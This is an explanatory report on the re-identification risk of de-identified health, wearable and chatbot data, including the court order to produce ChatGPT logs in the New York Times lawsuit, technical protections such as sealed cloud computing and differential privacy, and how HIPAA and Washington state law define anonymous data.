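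Some researchers think famous cases have led people to overestimate the risk. Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, argued in 2012 that the Weld case was highly unusual. Cambridge had nearly 100,000 residents but only about 54,000 registered voters, so the voter list could not rule out another man in Weld's ZIP code with the same date of birth. Sweeney could be confident partly because newspapers had reported that the governor collapsed at a graduation ceremony and went to hospital, whereas most patients' illnesses never make the news.

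That criticism of the original demonstration is fair, but the same method can also identify ordinary people. Sweeney's team later used it to name 241 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, and most of the names were correct.

The best-known count of attacks comes from El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. They searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 14 cases in which someone had re-identified records, not just estimated the risk. Only six of these involved health data. Researchers had carried out 11 of the 14 to demonstrate or measure a risk.

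On average, the attacks identified 26% of the records, or 34% for health data. These averages are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 5–48% and 0–74%. Some datasets were tiny. In one court case, for example, an expert identified 18 of 20 people from a cancer registry. No attack on a large database had identified a high proportion of its records.

Only two of the 14 attacks in the review used data de-identified to a recognised standard. One matched British census records to a survey, and the statistics office confirmed eight matches. The other, commissioned by the US health department, tested 15,000 patient records in which all 18 kinds of identifier listed in the US standard had been removed or made less precise. It correctly identified two patients, or 0.013%.

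El Emam and his co-authors concluded that most known attacks show only that badly de-identified data is easy to re-identify. They considered one low success rate too little evidence that the standards work. That rate also applies to tables, not free text. In the simulated attack on New York hospital notes, where redaction aimed to meet the same standard, the chance of identifying a patient reached 0.34%. This is about 25 times as high, but that attacker had a complete patient list.

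El Emam, Jonker and colleagues also had a financial stake in the answer. Their *Correction* (2015) disclosed that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company, and that all four authors did paid consulting on the subject. This doesn't make the count wrong, and other researchers can check it against the published studies.

Later reviews found more attacks but few on patient data. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, cite a count of 30 successful attacks published between 2011 and 2016. They found so few attempts on patient data that they had to include other kinds of data in their analysis. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a 2025 paper, reports that researchers have described no further methods that work when a secure system prevents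 users from bringing in other data for matching.

### The 2014 argument

In 2014, Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro, of the think tank ITIF, set out the sceptics' position for a wider audience in *Big Data and Innovation, Setting the Record Straight*. They argued that commentators had confused uniqueness with identification. The study of 1.5 million phone users, for instance, singled out nearly all of them but named nobody. Cavoukian and Castro also warned that exaggerated fears could lead organisations to stop sharing useful data, or to share it without de-identifying it.

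Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the Netflix attack, and his Princeton colleague Edward Felten replied in *No Silver Bullet* that demonstrations are a poor basis for estimating risk, because researchers stop once they have made their point. In the AOL case, the reporters named one user in about 650,000 but didn't try to name the rest, so that figure doesn't measure an attacker's success rate.

Narayanan and Felten also argued that any calculated risk depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows. A hospital may assume that outsiders know only a patient's age and town, but a colleague may also know the week of the operation. If the assumption is wrong, the hospital can't recall a file people have already downloaded.

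Much of this disagreement arose because the two sides had different kinds of data in mind. Cavoukian and Castro accepted that de-identification is difficult when a file contains many facts about each person. Helen's assistant collects that kind of data, so their argument gives her little reassurance, even if they are right about files with only a few facts per person.

### What a low count can show

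The number of known attacks depends on how many people try, how many succeed and how many of the successes become public. If one success in 100 became public, 14 known attacks would mean 1,400 successful attacks in total. Nobody knows the real proportion. Researchers and journalists usually publish a successful attack, but a blackmailer or an insurer has a reason to keep it secret.

The priest's case shows that such work can stay private for a long time. In 2023 The Washington Post reported that a group of Catholics in Denver had spent at least $4 million on app data to identify priests who used gay dating apps, and had shared its findings with bishops. The priests could not have detected the analysis, because the group used data it had bought.

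El Emam and his colleagues acknowledge the problem. They repeat an anecdote about a banker who matched loan applications to a cancer registry to find borrowers who were ill, and note that nobody would probably publish the details of such an attack. They also calculate that it would take 23 missing studies with a 10% success rate, or 65 with a 30% rate, to change their average significantly, and they consider such numbers plausible.

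Data breaches are easier to count than re-identifications because US health organisations have to report breaches, while re-identification has no similar register. Behre and colleagues put the 2023 total at 725 breaches, which exposed more than 133 million records. These figures give the sceptics some support, since a criminal who can steal medical records with names on them has less need to identify records without names.

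A low count is therefore useful evidence about attacks that people would want to publish. If it were easy to identify people in properly de-identified tables, ambitious researchers would probably have produced more examples by now. But the count can't show how often companies, relatives or governments identify people in secret.

### Scoring the risk of a dataset

Because attacks are so hard to count, organisations often estimate the risk of a dataset before they release it. El Emam and colleagues divide the risk into two parts:

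chance of re-identification = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

If there is a 5% chance that someone will try to find Helen in a file, and a 10% chance that the attempt will succeed, the overall risk that she is re-identified is 0.5%. The two chances are connected, because people are less likely to try when they expect to fail.

*Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* (Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues, 2025) measured the second part for 70 datasets that researchers can download or request. It grouped participants who shared all the quasi-identifiers in a dataset, such as age, sex and weight, as k-anonymity does. The smaller a participant's group, the higher their chance of being identified.

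They then calculated three kinds of score from 0 to 1: the share of participants whose chance of being identified exceeds a chosen limit, the chance for the most exposed participant, and the average chance across all groups. The mean scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.91, depending on the measure and on what the attacker was assumed to know. Seven of the 70 datasets still contained direct identifiers, such as initials or a full date of birth (which the researchers class as a direct identifier), although their owners had described them as anonymised or de-identified.

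The researchers used a trial called TOPPIC, which had 240 participants, to see how much coarsening would help.

| Change to the TOPPIC data | Groups | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 1 |
| Age, height and weight in bands of 10 | 123 | 0.27 |
| The same in bands of 20 | 52 | 0.07 |
| Small bands merged with their neighbours | 44 | 0.05 |
| Age also removed | 17 | 0.01 |
| Weight removed instead of age | 15 | 0.004 |

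Coarsening protected most participants much better, but the score for the most exposed participant stayed at 1 throughout because at least one person was always alone in a group.

These scores do not predict how many people an attacker will identify, because Rodriguez and colleagues did not try to identify anyone and left out attackers' motives and resources. With a score of 0.9, the overall risk might be tiny if nobody has a reason to identify the participants, or serious if the trial concerns a stigmatised illness and an employer has a list of who took part.

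Behre and colleagues try to account for the attacker when estimating risk. The organisation rates an attacker's motivation, skills and resources from 1 to 3, and their spreadsheet combines these ratings with features of the data and its security. This makes people think about who might attack, but the ratings are still judgements, because there are no reliable figures on how often anyone attempts re-identification.

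### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit has given people outside OpenAI a large set of de-identified ChatGPT conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. The two sides later agreed on 20 million, which OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

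They then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant chats. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million chats. A month later she extended the order to the authors who are also suing.

OpenAI's software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, and was also meant to remove passwords. In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) argued that this was not enough because the software was not designed to remove private details that don't directly identify anyone, such as a user's illness, finances or immigration status. It cited the AOL case, pointing out that the reporters who found Thelma Arnold worked for the Times, and noted that the court had let the Times withhold its own chat logs.

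OpenAI offered to search the sample for text from the publishers' articles and hand over only the matches, with statistics about the rest. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats were directly relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

The publishers wanted the other chats too, and the judges agreed that those chats could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. In Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, a Times spokesperson called OpenAI's account misleading and denied that any user's privacy was at risk.

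District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that he considered users' privacy adequately protected by the reduced sample, the de-identification and a protective order restricting the parties' use of the logs. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones the government had tapped, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

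OpenAI has since complied with the order, according to its page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It had said that the Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see the chats, so the order does not give the newspaper's reporters access. OpenAI also set up access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in resisting the order, but the research on redaction supports its main point. The logs are still much safer than AOL's were, because of restricted access rather than anonymisation. Only a limited group can see them, and a lawyer who tried to identify a user could face penalties. If a consultant recognised a user, the public might never hear about it, because the material is confidential.

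In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld reported that the parties would discuss privacy safeguards for these logs in a confidential conference (*OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026).

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting some logs and hiding its ability to search others. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI redacted the 20 million chats so heavily that they became "unusable". OpenAI had complained that de-identifying the same chats would leave too much private information in them. Both complaints could be justified, since software can delete harmless names from a news story and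 still leave a user's medical history.

In October, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word copies of articles in the 20 million chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). As of 2 November, the court had not decided whether the training was lawful (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

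### Do cheap attacks change the estimate?

The sceptics' estimate relies partly on attacks being too much trouble for most people. Suppose an investigator charges $500 to examine one anonymous chat history and identifies the writer one time in 20. Each success then costs $10,000, which few people would pay to identify a stranger. If a language-model agent had the same success rate at $4 an attempt, each success would cost $80. A blackmailer or an angry former partner might well pay that, so there could be many more attempts even if the agent is no better than the investigator.

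Cheap AI agents make much less difference for tables that hold only a few facts about each person. Matching such a table to a voter list was already cheap in the 1990s, when Sweeney bought her list for $20. The US health department's test identified only two patients in 15,000, largely because the remaining facts fitted too many people. A language model can't recover a birthday that the hospital has deleted. An attacker with an unnamed pulse recording would still need a named one to compare it with.

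The low re-identification counts from before 2011 are therefore still reasonable evidence about well-prepared tables, but weak evidence about chats and other long texts. Most of those early attacks required researchers with specialist skills, but an AI agent can now do much of the work for someone without them.

Independent teams could test whether the risk has risen by trying to re-identify people in the same properly de-identified files every year, using the latest models. Someone who holds the true identities would need to check every answer, and the teams would have to publish their failures as well as their successes. This would measure how often attempts succeed, but not how many people try.

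Attempts at re-identification are harder to measure. A publisher could add a few invented people to a file and create web pages that match their details. A message to the contact address on one of those pages would suggest that somebody had tried to identify records. AI companies may already have better evidence, since many AI agents run on their servers. They could report how many requests to re-identify people they detect and refuse, but those figures would exclude attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

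## What protects users better than removing names?

Nobody knows how many people try to re-identify records, so users are safer with protections that still work when somebody tries. Several such protections exist, and each guards against different people.

### Keeping data for less time

A company can't leak, sell or hand over data it has deleted. Deletion also leaves an attacker with less data to match. *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (2025) tested how the amount of data affects identification, using wrist recordings from a US health survey. The software had to recognise each person in groups of 100 by their walk.

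| Walking data per person | Recordings mixed at random | Trained on earlier walks, tested on later ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 78% | 28% |
| 30 minutes | 97% | 59% |

The last column better reflects a real attack, because people walk differently from day to day. Cutting the data to a tenth halved the attacker's success rate in that column to 28%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

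An assistant that deletes data is less useful because it loses its history. If it keeps only a month of Helen's data, it can't tell her that her resting pulse has risen since April. Deletion also doesn't affect copies that other people already hold or models that a company has already trained. A court can suspend deletion too, as OpenAI's users found when publishers obtained chats that the company was supposed to have deleted.

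### Fewer sensors and coarser signals

A company can also collect fewer kinds of data, or record them in less detail. Researchers have tested both on virtual-reality headsets, which track the head and both hands many times a second. Nair, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification*, used recordings of 500 people playing Beat Saber, a game of slashing blocks in time to music. They trained a model to identify the players, using 400 sessions from each, and tested it on later sessions.

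The model still identified every player when the researchers kept only one reading a second instead of 30, when they rounded every measurement to the nearest metre, and even when they added random errors with a standard deviation of two metres. With errors of five metres, it was more than 90% accurate.

Each of these changes made a single 30-second sample harder to recognise, but an attacker can compensate by combining many samples, as with pulse recordings. The changes would also spoil many uses of the data. In a shared virtual room, for example, people would struggle to keep a polite distance from someone whose position updated only once a second.

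Removing sensors worked much better in an earlier experiment that Nair and colleagues describe. A model identified 95% of 511 people from the position and rotation of their head and hands, but only 20% from head rotation alone. That experiment used less than five minutes of training data per person. Nair and colleagues had hundreds of sessions, and could identify everyone from a single number describing how the left hand was turned. Removing a sensor may therefore protect an occasional user much better than a daily one.

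Daily totals can hide a person among others if nothing else identifies them. Na and colleagues matched 4,720 adults by activity alone, using several levels of detail. The next table compares their results with those from the headsets.

| Data | Change | Identified before | Identified after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset motion, 511 people | Head and hands reduced to head rotation | 95% | 20% |
| Headset motion, 500 frequent players | 30 readings a second reduced to 1 | 100% | 100% |
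| Hip activity, 4,720 adults | 20-minute totals replaced by 4-hour totals | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Hip activity, 4,720 adults | 20-minute totals replaced by daily totals | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| Hip activity with age, sex and four other facts | 20-minute totals replaced by daily totals | 94.9% | 87.0% |

Hourly totals, which the table omits, protected people almost no better than 20-minute totals (5.6%). Daily totals cut the number of people identified from about 280 to 11, but they made little difference when the file also contained the six personal facts, which alone identify most of the adults. If a company's file includes Helen's full birth date, coarsening that date would protect her more than coarsening her step counts.

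Even a weekly average can identify someone. *The Anonymous Data Warehouse*, a framework for health apps, gives the example of an attacker who knows every resting heart rate that a person's watch recorded in one week. The attacker can calculate the average and look for it in the file. If only one user has that average, the attacker has found that person's row.

How much usefulness a company loses depends on what the data is for. *STELLA* (2026) describes software that recognises activities such as walking from motion sensors. Reducing the readings from 100 a second to 25 lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, to about 85%. An app that only needs to detect whether Helen is walking can therefore use a quarter of the readings. However, *STELLA* did not test whether the reduced data could still identify people, and the pulse system built by Shao and colleagues could still recognise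 people at 25 readings a second.

*From Coordinates to Context* (2025) measured both privacy and usefulness. Its software tries to recognise stress from phone data, and replaces GPS coordinates with a description of the places a person visits. With one version, an attacker's first guess at who the person was succeeded only a third to a half as often as with coordinates, and the data remained useful for recognising stress. To be 90% sure of including the right person, an attacker needed a list of about 35 candidates instead of about 10. This is a real improvement, but an employer who also knows everyone's age could soon narrow down a list of 35.

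Collecting less data can make intent harder to infer. ProAgent's glasses, for example, were much less accurate without the camera. An assistant that has to understand what its user is looking at can't replace the picture with a daily total, so its designers have to decide where the picture goes.

### Processing on the user's own device

If a phone or watch processes a recording itself, the company never has to receive it. This protects the user from the company's staff, from anyone who breaks into its servers, and from a court order sent to the company.

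*Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable* (Tussa, Heredia and Roy, 2025) describes building a device of this kind. The device hooks over the ear, weighs about 30 grams, and contains a camera, a microphone and a speaker. After hearing the phrase "hey dotty", it records the wearer's question and takes one photo if the question is about something in view.

The earpiece sends the wearer's speech and a photo to their phone over Wi-Fi. The phone turns the speech into text, and a small program classifies the words as a command, a question about the photo or ordinary conversation. One model describes the photo, and another, with about a billion parameters, handles conversation. The phone reads the answer aloud through the earpiece. On an iPhone 14 this took two to three seconds, and nothing went to a cloud server.

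The most obvious drawback is battery life. The earpiece draws 80 to 100 milliamps just listening for the phrase, which empties the battery in about two hours. To last all day, it could draw no more than about 8 milliamps on average, so the wearer has to turn listening on only for short periods, such as a walk to work. An assistant that offers help before anyone asks needs to sense far more often.

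The models are also much smaller than those in data centres. The wake-phrase detector was right 73.9% of the time on its validation data, and Tussa and colleagues tuned it to favour missing a request over recording by accident. They tested the system mostly among themselves, so there is little evidence yet of how well it would work for other people.

Local processing doesn't protect data on a phone that a thief has unlocked or that police have seized. In this system, the phone stores transcripts and scene descriptions in encrypted form. Users need to ask whether an app's conclusions stay on the device, as well as the recordings.

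It does even less for bystanders. The earpiece has no light to tell people nearby that it is recording, though its designers are considering one. *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* (Klosowski, 2026) describes a broader problem with Meta's and Google's smart glasses, which can record or describe whatever the wearer looks at. Companies used to present privacy as a personal choice, but the glasses don't give that choice to the people in front of them.

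### Sealed cloud computing

Larger models need more computing power than a phone has, so the phone sends requests for them to a server. Homomorphic encryption would let the server process a request without decrypting it, but it is still far too slow for large AI models. Apple and Google instead decrypt the request inside a server they designed to prevent anyone else, including their own staff, from reading it.

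Apple announced its system in June 2024. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a request from Helen's phone would go through these steps:

1. **Check the servers.** The phone asks for a few available servers. Each one must prove which software it is running with a statement signed by its hardware, a process called attestation. The phone rejects any server whose software is missing from a public log.
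2. **Encrypt the request.** The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
3. **Hide the sender.** The request travels through a relay run by another company, which conceals the phone's internet address. A single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without naming the user.
4. **Answer and delete.** The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Restarting the server also destroys the keys to anything left on its disk.

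The servers have no general logging, and engineers can't log in remotely, even during an emergency. The system that chooses a server for each request doesn't receive the sender's identity, so someone who broke into one server couldn't steer Helen's requests to it. Apple also promised to publish every version of the software within 90 days of adding it to the log, so outside researchers can look for hidden copying.

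Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review based only on Apple's announcement, called the design excellent but pointed out that Apple effectively controls the keys behind the attestation. A user who trusts the signed statement is therefore still trusting Apple. The review also noted that because the system keeps so few logs, engineers may not notice when a model starts to perform worse.

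The review raised a limit that also applies to Helen. Apple can remove her name from the information that accompanies a request, but not from the request itself. If she writes "I'm Helen Marsh and my knee hurts", the model still receives her name, so her protection comes from the server deleting the message rather than from anonymity.

Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centres, which now handle the most demanding requests. In June 2026 it announced a new Siri that runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model and on Nvidia chips, as Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that iPhones will still trust only software that Apple has approved, and that the parts most able to leak data must pass checks based on hardware from two independent companies. But it also says the Google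 servers would reach "the complete set of protections" only gradually over the summer, so early users of the preview had weaker protection. Apple also added a pop-up for features that send data to Google Cloud, according to *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (Christoffel, 2026).

#### Google's version

Google's counterpart, Private AI Compute, already supports intent inference. Google's *Private AI Compute* reports that the system helps Magic Cue, a Pixel 10 feature, offer more timely suggestions. The technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), describes protections much like Apple's: sealed servers, an outside relay and deletion when the session ends.

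Google paid the security firm NCC Group to examine the system, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises their findings. One weakness could let an attacker work out who sent a request from the timing of messages through the relay. The consultants rated it hard to exploit, and Google argued that the traffic of many simultaneous users would hide any one person. The review did not cover the phone apps that use the system or the AMD technology that seals some of its servers.

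The consultants concluded that a rogue employee would find it very hard to obtain users' data, but that Google as a whole could still do so. A central Google system decides which servers count as genuine, and the company could make it approve an altered server that sent a copy of every request elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware could include a way to extract the data.

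At launch, Google let outsiders check less of its system than Apple had promised for its own. Google published digital fingerprints of its software, which would let outsiders detect a change but not see what the software does. It said a later release would let experts inspect the attestation.

Attackers with access to the machines may also be able to break the seal. In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, in which the attacker places a small device between a server's processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, the attack can extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's sealed-computing technologies, and the stolen keys can then be used to undermine Nvidia's. The equipment costs less than $1,000. Google uses AMD's technology, and Apple's servers at Google use Intel's and Nvidia's.

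An attacker would still have to get into a guarded data centre and install the device unnoticed. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of the Google hardware it uses, so it doesn't rely on the sealing technology alone. An intruder who succeeded would see only the requests that reached that machine, and couldn't easily pick out Helen's. The attack is a greater threat to small cloud companies with weaker physical security.

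Sealed computing protects a request only while the server is answering it. If the assistant remembers Helen's preferences, it has to store them somewhere else, and if it emails her training plan to a friend, the friend's email provider gets a copy.

### Differential privacy

Companies also want to learn about large groups of users, for instance how many run at weekends. Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of randomness to set a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system publishes.

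Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. M is the procedure that produces the published result, and S is any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S:

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S]

P means probability, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, the results are equally likely with or without Helen's true data, so they reveal nothing about her. If ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely in one case as in the other. Unlike k-anonymity, this limit holds whatever else an attacker knows.

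#### A survey with coin flips

Suppose a running app asks 3,200 users whether they plan to run on Saturday. Each user's phone secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, the phone sends the true answer. If it lands tails, the phone flips again and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. On average, half the phones send the true answer and half send a random one.

If Helen plans to run, the chance that her phone sends "yes" is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If she doesn't, it is 1/4. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely if she plans to run, and a "no" is three times as likely if she doesn't. So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Anyone who sees her "yes" knows it could easily have come from the coin.

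The app can still estimate the total. Suppose it receives 1,440 yeses. About 800 of them should be random, since a quarter of all answers are random yeses. The other 640 come from the roughly half of users who answered truthfully, so about 1,280 of all 3,200 users plan to run, or 40%.

The coin flips make this estimate less accurate, typically adding an error of about 49 people, or 1.5 percentage points. In a survey of 100 users, the typical error would be nearly nine points.

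A company can get much better accuracy by collecting the true answers and adding randomness only to the published total. With the same ε, a standard method would typically change the total by about one person. But users must then trust the company with their true answers, so this version protects them only from people who see the published figure.

#### Why a year of answers adds up

Each further answer reveals a little more. In the worst case the values of ε add, so 365 daily answers give a total of about 401 (365 × 1.1, using the unrounded value of ε). One set of answers can then be up to e^401 times more likely than another, and a limit that large, a number with 175 digits, gives no protection.

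Suppose the app asks Helen every day whether she takes thyroid medication, and her true answer never changes. Over a year, her phone would send about 274 yeses if she takes it and about 91 if she doesn't, so anyone who counted them could tell which was true.

Her phone could avoid this by flipping the coins once and repeating the same answer all year. That works for a prescription, but not for intentions, which may change every day.

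In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues examined Apple's software. They found that each item a Mac sent had a privacy loss (ε) of 1 or 2, but the total could reach 16 a day, and the allowance reset daily. Apple objected to adding the values together because, it said, it did not link the different kinds of data. If so, users were relying on Apple's promise not to link them, as well as on the mathematics.

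#### Why it doesn't suit one person's intent

Differential privacy works well for statistics because the randomness averages out over many people. It works less well when an assistant is predicting what one person will do next, because there is no group to average over.

In the bus stop example, a calendar entry multiplied the odds that she was late by 20, which raised the assistant's estimate from 10% to 69%. If her phone reported the entry through the coin-flip method, the odds could at most triple. That would raise the estimate to 25%, too low to justify interrupting her. A larger ε would make the report more useful to the assistant, but it would also reveal more of what the method is meant to hide.

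Companies can still use differential privacy for statistics about how people use such an assistant. Google states that for usage statistics on Private AI Compute, it sees only anonymous figures, such as differentially private totals. That protects Helen from the people who study the statistics, but her individual suggestions need another protection, such as the sealed server.

### Federated learning

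Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Google has used it for its phone keyboard. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it on what the user has typed, and sends back only the changes to the model. The server averages the changes from many phones and distributes an improved model.

The model changes that users send can reveal the data behind them. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han started with a random image and calculated what change it would have caused in the model. They then adjusted the image until its change matched the one a user had sent. This method recovered some training pictures almost pixel for pixel, and it also recovered text. It works best when a change comes from only a few examples.

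Phones can defend against this by masking their changes so that the server can read only the sum. Developers can also use differential privacy, which adds randomness but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Even then, federated learning protects Helen only while the keyboard is learning from her. The finished model still has to use what she has just typed to predict her next word.

### Synthetic data

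A company can train a model on real records, then use it to invent new ones with similar patterns. Researchers receive the invented records, none of which belongs to a real person.

Synthetic records can still resemble the real ones too closely. If the original file includes a single 97-year-old marathon runner, a 97-year-old runner in the synthetic file strongly suggests that such a person took part. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso tested several generators and found that the synthetic data either failed to prevent attackers from making such inferences or lost much of its usefulness, and that it was hard to predict which would happen. Synthetic data therefore offered no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older methods of anonymisation.

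Synthetic data remains very useful for testing software, where the records only have to look realistic. A generator can also include differential privacy, which limits how much its output reveals about any one person. But differential privacy removes unusual patterns first, and a medical researcher may be looking for those patterns.

### Controlled research access

An organisation can keep the real data and decide who may use it. Researchers typically apply, explain their project and sign an agreement not to identify anyone. This keeps out casual attackers, but everyone else faces delays and paperwork.

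Limiting access to approved people can fail if one user is careless. Researchers at the University of Cambridge collected data from a Facebook personality quiz called myPersonality, removed the names, and gave access to more than 280 approved people at nearly 150 institutions. In 2018 New Scientist reported that a working username and password had been on the public web for about four years, after students posted them with some coursework. Anyone who found them could download the personality scores of about three million people.

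Agreements also need someone to enforce them. Nebeker and colleagues warn that most agreements for sharing research data include no process for enforcing the ban on re-identification. The US National Institutes of Health can withdraw funding from researchers it supports, but that threat has little effect on anyone else. In other cases, somebody has to discover the breach and then go to court. Nebeker and colleagues recommend enforceable penalties, and restricted access to raw sensor data that researchers can't summarise before sharing.

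Under a stricter arrangement, the data never leaves the system that stores it. In OpenSAFELY, a system for studying English medical records, researchers write their programs using dummy data. The programs then run on the real records, and staff check the results before researchers receive them. Researchers receive nothing else, so a stolen password would be much less useful because there is no file of patients to download.

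### What makers of wearables offer

Few of these protections are available to someone buying a watch. Klosowski (2026) reviewed ten popular makers for EFF in July, in *Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports*. The review covered how they handle government requests for data and whether they offer end-to-end encryption, which lets a company store data that only the user's own devices can read.

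| Protection | Makers that offer it |
|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption of stored health data | Apple |
| Regular reports on government requests | Apple, Google |
| Public promise to tell users about police requests | Apple, Google, Oura, Whoop |

EFF found none of these protections at Amazfit, Coros, Garmin, Hume, Polar or Suunto, though Suunto said it might publish reports in future. Oura added its promise only in June 2026, after a journalist repeatedly asked about government requests. Most of the companies encrypt data in transit and in storage but can still read it.

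Buyers can sometimes keep their data off the company's servers. Apple Watch owners can turn off cloud syncing, which leaves the health data on their phone. Some Garmin and Polar watches work without any connection, but their owners then need a cable or an unofficial app to move the data to another device.

EFF acknowledges that end-to-end encryption is harder to build and makes some AI features more difficult, because they would have to run on the user's own device. It argues that companies should at least offer it as an option.

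Apple's encryption also covers only the copy in its Health app. If Helen connects that app to Strava or ChatGPT, the other company receives a copy it can read, and her protection then depends on that company's rules for keeping, sharing and deleting it.

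## What does the law count as anonymous, and does it cover inferred intent?

Once another company holds a readable copy of Helen's data, the law limits what that company may do with it. But most privacy laws stop applying when data counts as anonymous, and the company may then keep, share or sell it without asking her. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) therefore describes the purpose of de-identification as "legal rather than technical".

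Under the main US rule for medical records, whether data counts as anonymous depends mostly on which details a file contains. The EU test also depends on who holds the file and what else that holder could find out.

### HIPAA's two routes

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs medical records in the United States. The New York hospital notes were redacted with its standard in mind. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two ways for a hospital to meet that standard.

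The first, called Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, account numbers, device serial numbers, full-face photos, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints. The hospital must also delete every date more precise than a year and every place smaller than a state. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

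Suppose a hospital holds the de-identified version of Helen's record, the one labelled K-7291. The table applies the list to each line.

| Line in the record | Does Safe Harbor allow it? |
|---|---|
| Code K-7291 | Yes, if the code isn't derived from her details and the hospital keeps the key secret |
| Born in 1985 | Yes |
| ZIP code 558 | Yes, because it covers Duluth, which has more than 80,000 residents |
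| Levothyroxine | Yes |
| Heart rate on 13 June, 09:00 to 09:54 | No, because of the date |

The hospital could delete "13 June" and keep the rest of the last line. But the 54 minutes would still match Helen's published race time, so a file can satisfy the list and yet contain a useful clue to someone's identity.

The hospital also must not have actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. HHS interprets this narrowly. Reading studies about re-identification does not by itself count as actual knowledge, so the hospital's managers could read about the New York experiment and still rely on the list.

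The second route requires an expert with statistical training to find, and document, that there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or combined with other information they could reasonably obtain. HHS sets no number for "very small". This route is more flexible. For example, an expert could approve exact dates for researchers who may use the data only on a secure system.

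HHS acknowledges that some risk remains under both routes, but HIPAA places no limits on the data afterwards, and the hospital may sell it. A buyer outside HIPAA who then identifies Helen has not broken HIPAA, although California bans most re-identification of patient data.

### Why HIPAA misses most watches and chatbots

HIPAA applies to health insurers, health-care providers that electronically handle standard transactions such as billing, the clearinghouses that process those transactions, and contractors working for any of them. It usually doesn't cover a company that sells watches or chatbot subscriptions to the public.

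The legal protection for a pulse recording can therefore depend on who collected it. HIPAA covers the recording if Helen's cardiologist lends her a monitor, but not if she buys a watch. When she has her hospital records sent to ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's. If the hospital hired an AI company to summarise its notes, HIPAA would apply to that company's work because it would be the hospital's contractor.

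### State laws and the FTC

Washington State wrote its My Health My Data Act to protect health data that HIPAA does not cover. Most of the act took effect in March 2024. A company needs a person's consent to collect more health data than it needs to provide the service they requested, and a separate signed authorisation to sell health data. Users can sue companies that violate the act.

The act's definition of health data covers facts that a company infers from other information, including by machine learning. If a shop deduces from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant, the act protects that deduction. The act's definition of de-identified data is stricter than HIPAA's list. Data qualifies only if it cannot reasonably be used to infer information about an identifiable person, or be linked to that person or their device. The company must also promise publicly not to re-identify anyone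 and impose the same duty on recipients by contract.

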